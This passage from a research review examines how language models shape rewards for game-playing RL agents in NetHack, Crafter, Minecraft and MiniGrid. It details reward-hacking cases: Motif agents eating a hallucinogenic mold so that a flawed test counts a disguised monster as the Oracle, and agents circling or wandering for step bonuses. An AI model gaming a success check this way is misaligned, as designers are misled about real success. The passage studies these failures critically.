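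When Mitsides and colleagues withheld the agent's results and the earlier levels from the language model, the score fell to 40.91. The gain therefore depended on matching the exercises to what the agent could currently do, and general knowledge of what makes a good exercise did not help by itself. They add that telling useful practice levels from distracting ones is still an open problem.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, object to having a model propose tasks in advance, because many proposals turn out to be impossible or already mastered. In their system, one language model explores the game and then describes what it did, and a second learns from these examples. One learner they trained mastered 10 of Crafter's 22 achievements when the first model proposed tasks in advance, and 11 when it explored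 first. Also giving the first model feedback on the learner's weaknesses raised the total to 15, so here too most of the improvement came from information about the learner.

### Interesting to whom?

OMNI's labels are meant to reflect what people in general find interesting. They are a starting assumption about which activities tend to be worthwhile, and they don't account for what a particular designer wants. For example, someone who wants an agent to build large houses needs it to collect a lot of wood, which OMNI would label boring. The labels also don't assess how the agent does a task. In the Crafter experiment, every successful episode earned a reward of 1, however wasteful the agent's route was.

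Such a prior is most useful when nobody knows yet what the agent will have to do. Zhang and colleagues compare it to children's play and scientific curiosity, which often build skills long before anyone has a use for them. Results on the boring tasks in Crafter support the comparison, because agents improved at them by practising other tasks. A designer who wanted ten pieces of wood would have got better results from OMNI than from learning progress alone, even though OMNI classed that goal as boring. The prior can therefore help exploration even when the language model has no information about what the designer wants.

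The main objection is that the prior carries the biases of the model's training text. Zhang and colleagues rely on the fact that people write about what they find interesting or boring, but what people like to write about isn't always what an agent needs to learn. Minecraft players probably write more about castles and dragons than about carrying stone back and forth. Some groups of people also write more of the text than others. A model that favours familiar ideas could steer agents away from skills that nobody has thought to describe. Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that OMNI-EPIC's worlds resemble ones in the training data.

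There is some direct evidence on how well models match people's interests, though it comes from mathematics. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, had 63 people and 12 language models rate how interesting a small set of competition problems were. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group. By this measure, the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

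The models did much worse at reflecting how people differ. On a 100-point scale, the ratings from two halves of the human group were typically 9.5 points apart, while GPT-5's were 21.2 points from people's. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also only weakly matched people's. The reasoning models' ratings of interest were almost the same as their ratings of difficulty, which was much less true of people. If the same holds for games, a language model could be good at judging what most players would enjoy but poor at judging what a particular designer wants.

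Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a system optimises against it, for example by training a task generator to produce whatever the model rates highly. They suggest having people rate the model's choices and training the model further on those ratings, as often as necessary. This training could also adapt the model to a particular game or purpose, but the designers would then have to say which tasks they care about.

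## What happens when a language model's preferences become the reward?

OMNI uses a language model's judgement to decide what an agent practises, but the reward comes from a success test. Motif turns a language model's choices between pairs of NetHack messages into the reward.

NetHack suits this method because about 10–20% of its screens already include a short caption, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues collected these messages from ten agents training to maximise the game's score, saving 100 games per agent after every 100 million steps. They then drew 500,000 random pairs from the collection.

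### From comparisons to a reward

In the first phase, Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023, judges each pair. It is prompted to set out its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and name the better one or neither. The default prompt also includes an instruction to prefer agents that raise their score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.

Llama 2 could make a sensible choice even when its reasoning was flawed. In one published answer, it prefers a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone.", partly because a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon, although the message describes a staircase leading up.

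In the second phase, a small network called the reward model reads each message m and gives it a number r(m). The numbers for two messages a and b translate into a predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers a:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If opening a door has the number 2 and bumping into a wall has 0, the network predicts that Llama 2 will choose the door with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to Llama 2's choice, and training reduces the average loss. The loss is 0.13 if Llama 2 chose the door and 2.13 if it chose the wall. If it chose neither, the loss is the average of the two, 1.13. The loss for "neither" is smallest when both messages have the same number, so training on that answer moves their numbers closer together.

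In the third phase, an agent trains by PPO on the new reward, with or without the game's own. Klissarov and colleagues first rescale the numbers to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then make two corrections:

reward = r(m) / N³ if r(m) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. Suppose that "You find a hidden door." has a rescaled number of 1.6. It earns the agent 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third. However often the message comes up, the total stays below 2.

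The count correction is essential because without it, agents got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their action set didn't support. ELLM's once-per-episode filter solved a similar problem.

The cut-off at the median removes noise from Llama 2's less reliable choices, but it also removes most of the information about which messages the model ranked lowest. Messages about kicking a kitten rank near the bottom, yet they earn the agent zero, like every other message in the lower half.

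### A higher score than from training on the score

When the task was to maximise NetHack's score, agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The comparison slightly favours the language model because a sentence in the default prompt names three ways to score points. When Klissarov and colleagues deleted that sentence, the agents did less well but still played well, so Llama 2 could largely recognise progress in a famous game without those hints. Motif also worked without recordings of good games, losing little performance when the team discarded every game with more than 700 points.

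Agents trained on the score rushed downstairs, where new levels bring points and gold, and met monsters too strong for them. Those trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Motif's reward also arrives earlier, because an agent earns some of it for opening a door, before finding anything on the other side.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language models to play NetHack. It relies mainly on a measure derived from human games because the score is an imperfect guide to progress.

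Three other tasks give a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth dungeon level. For the second level, Motif's agents learned faster than agents with random network distillation but ended up with a lower success rate. For the third and fourth, where the other agents never succeeded, Motif's agents made substantial progress even without the task reward, and more with it. Klissarov and colleagues also tried giving every message the same reward, which wasn't competitive with Motif, so the language model's preferences contributed more than a bonus for seeing messages would.

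Klissarov and colleagues also looked at how agents treated the pet that accompanies the player. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, since this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone killed it in 33.4% of games, though this varied widely between runs (± 25.1 points). The researchers see this as a sign that the reward matches human intuition. But because the cut-off removes most penalties, the agents may have spared their pets only because killing them earned no reward.

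### How agents hallucinated the Oracle

The hardest task pays 50 for finding the Oracle, several levels down. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on it without using human demonstrations. Agents trained on Motif's reward and the task reward together succeeded in about 30% of games. (A later retelling by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, puts the figure at 40%.)

When Klissarov and colleagues watched the games, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level. The agents had learned a different route to the reward:

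1. Survive, for thousands of steps if necessary, until a yellow mold turns up. This is a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse. The character starts to hallucinate, and other monsters take on random appearances.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

The task's success test checks whether a nearby character appears to be the Oracle, so it accepts the hallucination.

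Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unwanted behaviour when an agent trains on their sum. Agents trained only on Motif's reward played in ways people would recognise as sensible, while agents trained only on the task reward never discovered the trick.

The second half of that comparison is weak evidence. Agents with only the task reward didn't find the real Oracle either, so their failure to cheat doesn't mean the task reward was sound. The reward's test was flawed from the start, but an agent had to survive long enough and fight well enough to discover the flaw.

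The sizes of the rewards support this explanation. With the published weights, passing the test adds 10 × 50 = 500 to the agent's reward, while a message with a rescaled number of 1.6 adds 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. Once an agent had passed the test a few times, the task reward would have outweighed almost any reward from the messages. Llama 2's preferences therefore mattered mainly for getting the agent to pass the test the first time.

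Dharna and colleagues report a similar view, that the language model's guidance made the search powerful enough to reach rarer parts of the game. D'Oro describes the result in the blog post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. A commenter on the post, who had discussed it with D'Oro, gives the same explanation, that reinforcement learning found the trick and the extra reward made the agent capable enough to do so.

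The preferences may also have encouraged one of the steps. Two of the messages that Motif rewards most prompt the player to choose whether to eat a corpse, in one case a sewer rat's. An agent that collects these rewards will often be one keystroke away from eating a corpse. This would explain how agents first came to eat yellow molds, but it is only a guess.

The team changed the test to reject hallucinating agents, to see whether Motif could also lead agents to the real Oracle. Agents with both rewards still succeeded, though less often. So the improvement in exploration was real, but the original 30% overstated how often it led agents to the real Oracle.

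### The same request in different words

A small change to the prompt also removed the trick. Klissarov and colleagues kept the stated preferences but asked Llama 2 to summarise the "obvious effect" of each message, comment on its uncertainty and choose the message more likely to show improvement. With this prompt and the original success test, agents learned to descend through the dungeon and find the Oracle as intended.

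This is encouraging, because a reward from a language model can evidently steer an agent away from an easy exploit. But the designer wanted the same thing in both prompts, and could not have told from the wording which one would lead to drug use. Testing the prompts on the score task would not have helped, because they gave similar results there. Unlike potential-based shaping, Motif's formula does not guarantee that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. D'Oro warns that combining rewards meant to align other kinds of models could cause similar problems.

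A larger language model didn't prevent the problem. On the original Oracle task, agents succeeded much more consistently with Llama 2 70B than with the 13B or 7B version. If most of those successes were also hallucinations, the better judge led to more cheating because it produced more capable agents. Success also rose with model size on the task of reaching the third level, where agents had to actually make the descent.

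### Steering agents with a sentence

Motif's designers can change the sentence in the prompt that tells the language model what to prefer, then train a new agent. Klissarov and colleagues did this for three kinds of behaviour, with five training runs each, and compared the results with those from a prompt that stated no preference.

| Requested behaviour | Improvement | 95% interval | Messages that rose in the ranking |
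|---|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | +106% gold | 64–157% | "You hear someone counting money." |
| Go down the dungeon | +17% descents | 9–26% | "The door resists!" |
| Fight | +150% kills | 140–161% | "You hit the newt.", "The jackal bites!" |

Motif's best evidence for intent capture is that one sentence moved the agents' behaviour in the requested direction while the game and the message pairs stayed the same. The effect on descents may have been smaller because the messages mention the level less often than doors and fights.

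Each prompt also contained prohibitions. The gold collector, for example, was supposed to avoid fighting and going downstairs. The reported improvements cover only the requested activity, so they don't show whether the agents obeyed the prohibitions.

The fighting prompt also had the unwanted effect of raising the ranking of "Really attack the little dog?", the confirmation message shown before a player attacks a peaceful creature or a pet. Most people who ask for an agent that fights monsters would assume that this excludes its own dog, but the designers hadn't said so, and the reward followed the word "combat". It also favoured being bitten by a jackal, which is a form of combat. Steering tests whether a reward follows the wording of a request, which can differ from what the person meant.

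### ONI: learning the reward during play

Motif needs recorded games before it can start. The recordings took an extra billion steps of play and came from agents trained on the score, even when the final task was supposed to have only a sparse reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement with a system called ONI, which sends messages to a language model while the agent plays and updates the reward as the answers come back.

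A training run of 2 billion steps took about 20 hours. In that time, Llama 3.1 8B labelled around 810,000 messages, or about 0.04% of what the agent observed. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to use the labels:

- a table that stores whether the language model called each message helpful, and gives unlabelled messages no reward;
- a small network that learns from these labels and can also judge new messages;
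- a network trained on comparisons between pairs, as in Motif.

The second version matched Motif on the score and staircase tasks but did worse on the Oracle task. Comparing pairs had no clear advantage, and even the table came close, probably because the same useful messages recur in the early levels. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the table did much worse, while the network that could generalise still performed well.

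An even simpler baseline raises doubts about how much understanding these tasks require. It uses no language model during training. It sums standard word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) for each message and for a sentence describing the goal, then rewards similarity between the two sums. With Motif's count correction, which discourages repetition, this baseline matched or came close to Motif and ONI. Without the correction, it never succeeded on any of the three sparse-reward tasks. Most of the gain therefore required only the correction and a rough association with killing, gold and stairs.

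The baseline failed when the details of the request mattered. Zheng and colleagues asked for one agent that collects gold without killing monsters and another that kills monsters without collecting gold. ONI's agents specialised as requested, but the baseline's two agents behaved almost identically, since both requests mention gold and monsters.

This experiment measures both the requested and the forbidden activity, which fills part of the gap in Motif's steering results. However, the researchers also changed the worked examples in ONI's prompts to suit each goal. Finding five gold pieces was an example of a helpful event in one prompt and of an unhelpful one in the other. The language model therefore had the right answers for some of the most common events.

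Zheng and colleagues knew that agents could hack the Oracle task. They kept it as a challenging test of sparse rewards, but don't report whether their own agents hallucinated. ONI succeeded less often than Motif, which could mean that ONI's agents explored less well or that they cheated less often.

They also reran Motif with newer language models and found no significant difference between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the score and Oracle tasks, so by 2024 a small model was good enough to judge short NetHack messages.

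### MaestroMotif: a reward for each skill

A single reward makes it hard to specify a sequence of actions, such as finding food in one part of the dungeon before going to another. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) split the problem into five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, dealing with shopkeepers, and using altars to identify cursed items. People describe each skill in words, and Llama 3.1 70B compares pairs of events to produce a separate reward for each skill. A larger Llama model writes code that decides when each skill starts and stops.

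The agent learns all five skills in the same games, so going down, for example, gives it chances to practise trading. When a person later describes a new task, the larger model writes a program that switches between the skills, and the agent needs no further training.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for each task | Trained on task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
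| Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

A longer task required the agent to discover the Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach the Delphi. MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.9% of games and Motif in none. Adding all of MaestroMotif's instructions to Motif's prompt made no real difference, so the gain came from dividing the work into skills.

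The skills also required better captions, because messages alone gave too little context to judge whether an agent was following a particular request. The team added the dungeon level, the character's experience level, and how much each had changed over the past 100 steps. Without these statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of the full system's.

The human designers also supplied many of the limits. In the prompt for every skill, they included an instruction to refuse, above everything else, to anger the character's god, and in the trading prompt they warned against stealing. The rewards can reflect these wishes because the designers wrote them into the prompts.

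MaestroMotif's tests avoid the Oracle exploit because a hallucinated monster doesn't move the agent to another level. The paper instead justifies choosing the Delphi on the grounds that players must pass through that level to win but don't have to meet the Oracle. It reports no search for other hacks. Motif's 2% can't be used to estimate how many of its earlier successes were genuine, because the agents behind that figure trained without the task reward.

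Reaching a level is still a narrow definition of success. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5 played NetHack directly, something Llama could barely do in MaestroMotif's tests. Claude dug down to level 11 with its character still at the lowest experience level, then died after praying at the wrong time. A test based on depth alone would count that game as a success. A later version, which had a record of lessons from earlier games, waited until prayer was safe and survived. It scored 25,822, compared with 576.

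### Judging events without a stated goal

*C²T* (2026) applies Motif's method outside games, to train traffic lights. A language model compares descriptions of traffic, including pairs chosen to differ in safety, and the resulting reward supplements an existing one. A safety mask restricts the use of the learned reward, so the system doesn't depend on that reward alone to prevent dangerous behaviour.

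In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), other researchers tested Motif without telling the language model what the agent was supposed to achieve. They withheld the task during training because the agent had to learn things that would be useful for many possible tasks. The language model wrongly assumed that the agent had to go to a particular place. The reward model trained on its choices then predicted held-out preferences correctly only 50.2% of the time, which is about chance.

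Llama 2 didn't need a stated preference in NetHack because the game has a well-known goal and decades of written advice. An unfamiliar environment has neither, so a language model has to guess the goal and can't provide preferences that are useful for training.

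## Can a written reward change the goal the agent pursues?

A reward meant to lead an agent to its goal can be worth more than the goal itself. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

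Klassen shows the problem in a smaller example. A cyclist moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last one. Every move along the row costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move forward. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still costs 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. The cyclist can therefore always earn more by making another trip before it finishes.

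If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move back, the cyclist loses 2 points on a trip forward and back, as it did originally. It gains nothing by circling, but it still gets an immediate reward for moving in the right direction.

### Added rewards that can't change the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

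F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa. This holds even if the potentials are bad guesses. Adding a reward of this form is called potential-based shaping.

The guarantee holds because the potentials cancel along the agent's path. If an episode takes three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

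(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. For example, with potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 0 and γ = 0.99, the three discounted rewards are 0.98, 0.96 and −2.94, which add up to −1. An agent that returned to the first state and took five steps would also get a total of −1. Since the extra reward changes the value of every route from the same start by the same amount, it doesn't change which route is best.

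The extra reward changes how the agent learns, because the first two steps now bring an immediate reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping learns just like one whose initial estimates of future reward include the potentials. The potentials are therefore a hint about where to look, which later experience can correct. In the terms used for Auto MC-Reward and ELLM, this is pure exploration shaping.

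Other kinds of added reward have no such guarantee. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes, explains that Ng and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about how states can follow one another, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the set of best policies. Other kinds may still be harmless in a particular game, but someone has to check that they are.

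### The best way to earn the cow reward

None of the four example programs that Li and colleagues published for Auto MC-Reward has the potential-based form. Their paper doesn't work out what behaviour would earn the most reward under each program, but a reader can work it out from the printed code and the discount factor of 0.99.

The program for reaching a cow gives these rewards:

| What happens in one step | Reward |
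|---|---|
| A healthy agent moves, with no cow in view | 0.1 |
| A healthy agent moves closer to a visible cow | 0.1 |
| A healthy agent stands still or turns, with no cow in view | −0.1 |
| An injured agent moves, with no cow in view | −0.9 |
| The agent comes within 2 metres of a cow | At most 1.1 |

Under this program, wandering forever is worth about 10, while reaching a cow is worth at most 1.1 if that ends the episode. Wandering for 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds of play, is worth more than reaching the cow. The best policy under this reward is to keep walking and stay more than 2 metres from cows, at least until time is nearly up.

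If the episode continues after the agent reaches the cow, the best policy under the same code is sensible: the agent stays close to the cow and collects up to 1.1 at every step, for a total of up to 110. So whether the reward matches the task depends on when episodes end, which the prompt for GPT-4 doesn't specify.

The penalty for injury, which GPT-4 presumably included to keep the agent safe, has a similar flaw. It applies at every step until the agent is back at full health, whereas dying subtracts about 1 point once and ends the episode. If a wound takes 12 steps or more to heal, an agent with no cow nearby would score higher by dying at once than by recovering and continuing to wander.

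The diamond program is better, but it has the same flaw as the cyclist's reward. The program gives 0.1 for each step towards a visible diamond and −0.1 for each step away from one. But the code receives only the blocks in view, so an agent that turns around first can walk away without a penalty.

Suppose the agent is in an open tunnel, 6.1 metres from a diamond. It can repeatedly walk 20 steps towards the diamond and 20 steps back. Each lap takes 64 steps, including 24 for the two turns. Repeating the lap forever is worth about 3.8, while walking straight to the diamond is worth about 2.7.

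When lava is also in view, a step towards the diamond earns nothing, because the lava penalty cancels the reward. The agent then has only the reward for reaching the diamond to guide it, when it needs the most help.

### Why the agents found cows anyway

Auto MC-Reward's agents reached cows more than twice as often as their starting policy did. If they were trained with the published reward program, they succeeded even though avoiding cows would have earned the most reward.

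The training method helps explain how this could happen, because PPO makes actions more likely when they bring more reward than the agent's second network predicted. An agent that moves on half of its steps and stands or turns on the other half can expect about 0 from wandering, so the 1.1 for reaching a cow is well above the prediction. But if it moves on more than about 56% of its steps, wandering is worth more than 1.1. Once the second network predicts this accurately, reaching a cow brings less reward than predicted, and PPO makes it less likely. The reward would therefore encourage the agent to reach cows at first, but discourage it as the agent learned to move on more of its steps.

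Training probably ended before that happened. A run of 256,000 frames is only 128 full-length cow episodes, and each PPO update is small. The agents also started with a policy that could already walk and look around, and the penalty for drifting from that policy discouraged them from learning to only wander. A longer run would easily test this explanation, because the success rate should rise and then fall if it is right.

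Other agents may not be trained under the conditions that protected these ones. A longer run, a better learning algorithm or a weaker penalty for drifting would each bring an agent closer to the best policy under the written reward. DreamerV3, for example, trained for about 390 times as many steps. A good success rate after a short run is therefore poor evidence that a reward function is safe to optimise further.

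### Common failures in reward code

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Youting Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for failures like these in MiniGrid, a game simple enough to repeat their main experiments ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote reward code to supplement the game's reward for success. Agents then trained from scratch with PPO for 3,000 episodes.

For some agents, Haiku first revised the code in up to three rounds. In each round, an agent trained with the draft for 500 episodes, a program compared the agent's reward with its success rate and issued warnings, and Haiku rewrote the code based on the results. The table shows average success rates on five of the tasks.

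| Task | No added reward | First draft | Revised code | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap (get past lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal across rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey-8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor (key and locked door off a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |

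In these five tasks, the written rewards helped where agents rarely succeeded without them and did harm where agents already succeeded fairly often. This would make sense if the rewards mainly help agents explore, because an agent that regularly reaches the goal by itself has less to gain from guidance, but a flawed reward can still mislead it. Rewards written by people carried the same risk, and in FourRooms they did the most harm.

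The table also compares the revised code with human-written rewards, which was not done for Auto MC-Reward. The revised code did about as well as the human-written rewards on DoorKey and much better on KeyCorridor, though its results on KeyCorridor varied widely between runs (± 28.5 points).

Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of failure in the first drafts. In one, which they call reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One draft for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever is worth 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

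The other common failure was misreading the game's interface. In MiniGrid, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent left and right, but some drafts treated the action numbers as compass directions. Others used information that the game doesn't provide. These errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the actions and inputs, so they were due more to incomplete prompts than to a limit of the language model.

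In one published series of revisions, Haiku repaired a DoorKey reward that gave too much for holding the key. The first draft gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key forever would be worth a discounted total of 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. After 500 episodes with this draft, the agent succeeded 29% of the time.

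Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key and added rewards for progress across the room, which raised the success rate to 67%. Larger bonuses then raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the continuing rewards for exploration and instead penalised the agent if it hadn't moved for 60 steps. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

### Where the improvement came from

Agents' success depended much more on which draft of the reward function they received than on the random seed. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 points across ten drafts with the same seed, but 0.3 points across ten seeds with the same draft. In a smaller experiment that combined five drafts with five seeds, the choice of draft accounted for about 96% of the variation, with a 95% interval of 66–100%. Results from a single reward function,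 like those published for Auto MC-Reward, may therefore be a poor guide to how another would perform.

Extra training didn't explain the gains from revision. Agents without an added reward still succeeded only 4.7% of the time on DoorKey after 4,500 episodes, the same total the revised agents had. Giving Haiku another try wasn't enough either. When the team told Haiku the agent's reward and success rate but not its typical failures, KeyCorridor success fell from 86.7% to 11.5%.

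Much of the benefit came from Haiku's skill at applying a fixed list of warnings about reward design that people had written, including one against giving a bonus at every step. When Haiku was given this list and the agent's results, but no diagnosis of what had gone wrong in that run, the success rate on KeyCorridor was 70.7%. The difference between this and the full system's success rate could be due to chance.

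In the strictest test, three language models received a complete description of the game and the same general advice before writing their first drafts. The test then compared each first draft with its revision.

| Model | DoorKey, first draft | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
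| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after Wang and colleagues corrected for the higher chance of a false positive when making six comparisons. Each comparison had only ten pairs of runs, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from revision. But it does mean that a good initial description can produce much of the improvement that seemed to come from revision in the first experiment.

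Choosing among several drafts was a strong alternative to the full diagnosis. Haiku wrote two drafts and then two revisions without specific warnings, and the team kept the best of the four. Agents then succeeded 98.4% of the time on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% with the full diagnosis. These differences could also be due to chance.

Automatic diagnosis introduces its own errors. The program warned of reward hacking when an agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. Two simulated running tasks had no success test, so no episode counted as a success and the warning appeared every time. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

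### Repairs and their costs

The simplest remedy for reward flooding is to give each bonus only once per episode. Bonuses of 0.2 for a key and 0.25 for a door then can't add up to more than 0.45, however long the agent delays. ELLM and DreamerV3 both limit their rewards this way. The agent may still take a detour for a bonus it doesn't need, and it gets no guidance between bonuses.

The number of bonuses an agent can collect also has to be small. Auto MC-Reward fixed the agent that moved back and forth by rewarding only new positions. This stops the back-and-forth movement, but a Minecraft world has so many positions that an agent could keep collecting the reward for a whole episode. In the cow task, an agent that walked endlessly would still earn a return of about 10 from a bonus of 0.1 for each new position.

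Another remedy is to make success worth more than everything else combined. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) did this for robot arms in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote the smaller rewards and the success test, and a formula set the reward for success:

R = 10 · T · max(b, 1)

Here T is the maximum number of steps in an episode and b is the sum of the bonuses at the final step. If the bonuses are never larger earlier in the episode than at the final step, success earns at least ten times as much as the agent could have collected along the way. In the cow task, R would be 10 · 2,000 · 1 = 20,000, much more than the agent could earn by wandering.

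The drawback is that the agent also has more to gain from any mistake in the success test. In Motif's Oracle task, the reward for success was already much larger than the rewards for messages, which made the hallucination trick more attractive. The danger is greater when a language model writes both the test and the reward.

Designers can also fade out the written reward during training, as SGRL does with its restrictions on the agent's actions. By the end, the agent trains only on the original reward, so it may unlearn habits that the written reward taught it. But someone has to choose the schedule, and the agent must by then earn the original reward often enough to keep learning. Li and colleagues' agents almost stopped finding diamonds when trained on the sparse reward alone, so fading out the written reward in that setup might have destroyed the skills it had taught.

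### Language models that write potentials

Potential-based shaping avoids these problems in theory, and several recent systems have a language model supply the potentials. For the diamond task, the potential could rise as the agent gets closer to a visible diamond and return to 0 when the diamond is out of view. If the agent turned away, it would lose all the reward it had gained by approaching, so walking in laps would earn nothing extra.

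The cow reward's bonus for walking has no such replacement, because a walk that ends where it started leaves the potential unchanged. The bonus was probably useful, since cows are often out of sight and the agent has to move around to find one. The safe form therefore excludes some rewards that help exploration as well as harmful ones.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) compared the two approaches in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small model that reads images and text chose which of two pictures of a simulated robot was closer to the goal. As in Motif, a network learned to turn these choices into numbers. The system mapped the numbers to between 0 and 0.9 and used them as potentials, so that the potential stayed below the goal's reward of 1. Otherwise, subtracting the potential at the end could make the reward for success negative, as the −2.94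 in the three-step example would.

On the five tasks in the main comparison, potentials helped agents learn faster than the sparse reward alone. When the researchers instead added the learned numbers directly to the sparse reward, agents did about as well on two tasks, but the added reward interfered with learning on the other three. The model chose correctly only 55–75% of the time on these tasks, so the direct rewards often encouraged the wrong behavior.

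In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, agents eventually learned to open a door, though the wrong answers tended to slow them down at first. Once about 60% of the answers were right, agents learned faster than they did with random answers.

With potential-based shaping, an agent's eventual success is almost no evidence that the language model understood the task. Only the speed of learning is evidence of that, and it is weak evidence. Müller and Kudenko suggest that wrong potentials may sometimes help just by making the agent explore more.

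*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers either use potentials or explain why they need a more general reward. It notes that the policy-invariance guarantee doesn't cover Eureka or Text2Reward, two well-known systems that write reward code. The guarantee can also fail in the paper's own system, where a language model scores states from 0 to 1. According to the paper, the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the scores are malformed or out of range.

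Even a correct implementation may not help the agent learn. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) proposes three ways to build potentials from a language model's feedback and notes that they can slow learning as well as speed it up. Free-form rewards often work well without any guarantee. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained with generated reward code matched or outperformed those trained with experts' code on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks.

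Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations. A second language model compared the agent's situation with a list of milestones, drawn up from the task description and one successful attempt, to estimate how much of the task the agent had completed. These estimates served as potentials.

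But the cancellation that makes potentials safe also removes most information about what happened along the way. Two failed attempts with the same start and the same final potential get the same total, even if one made steady progress until a late mistake and the other spent most of its time undoing its own work. To distinguish such attempts in training, Zhao and colleagues discounted future rewards more steeply than the potential formula requires, so that the intermediate potentials no longer cancelled.

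In six comparisons, success rates were 3 to 8 points higher than with a reward for the final outcome alone. The new reward also credited each step separately, so the gain can't be attributed to giving up the guarantee. The experiments include no version with full cancellation, which would have shown how much the guarantee lowers success rates.

The guarantee has a further drawback for anyone who hopes a language model will understand what they want. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies under the original reward, including any that exploit a mistake in it. If hallucinating the Oracle was the best way to pass Motif's test, it would still be the best way with potentials added.

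If the original reward treats reaching a diamond with a worn-out pickaxe and with a working one as equal successes, potential-based shaping also can't make the agent prefer the working one. A language model's reward can add that preference only if it is able to change which policy is best, and the designer then has to check whether the change is the intended one.

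## What would show that a written reward captured what the designer wanted?

A written reward can produce the same success rate in the training world whether it captures what the designer wanted or only helps the agent explore. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to change the training, the request or the world. Four such changes would lead to different behaviour in each.

| Change | If the reward only helps exploration | If the reward captures intent |
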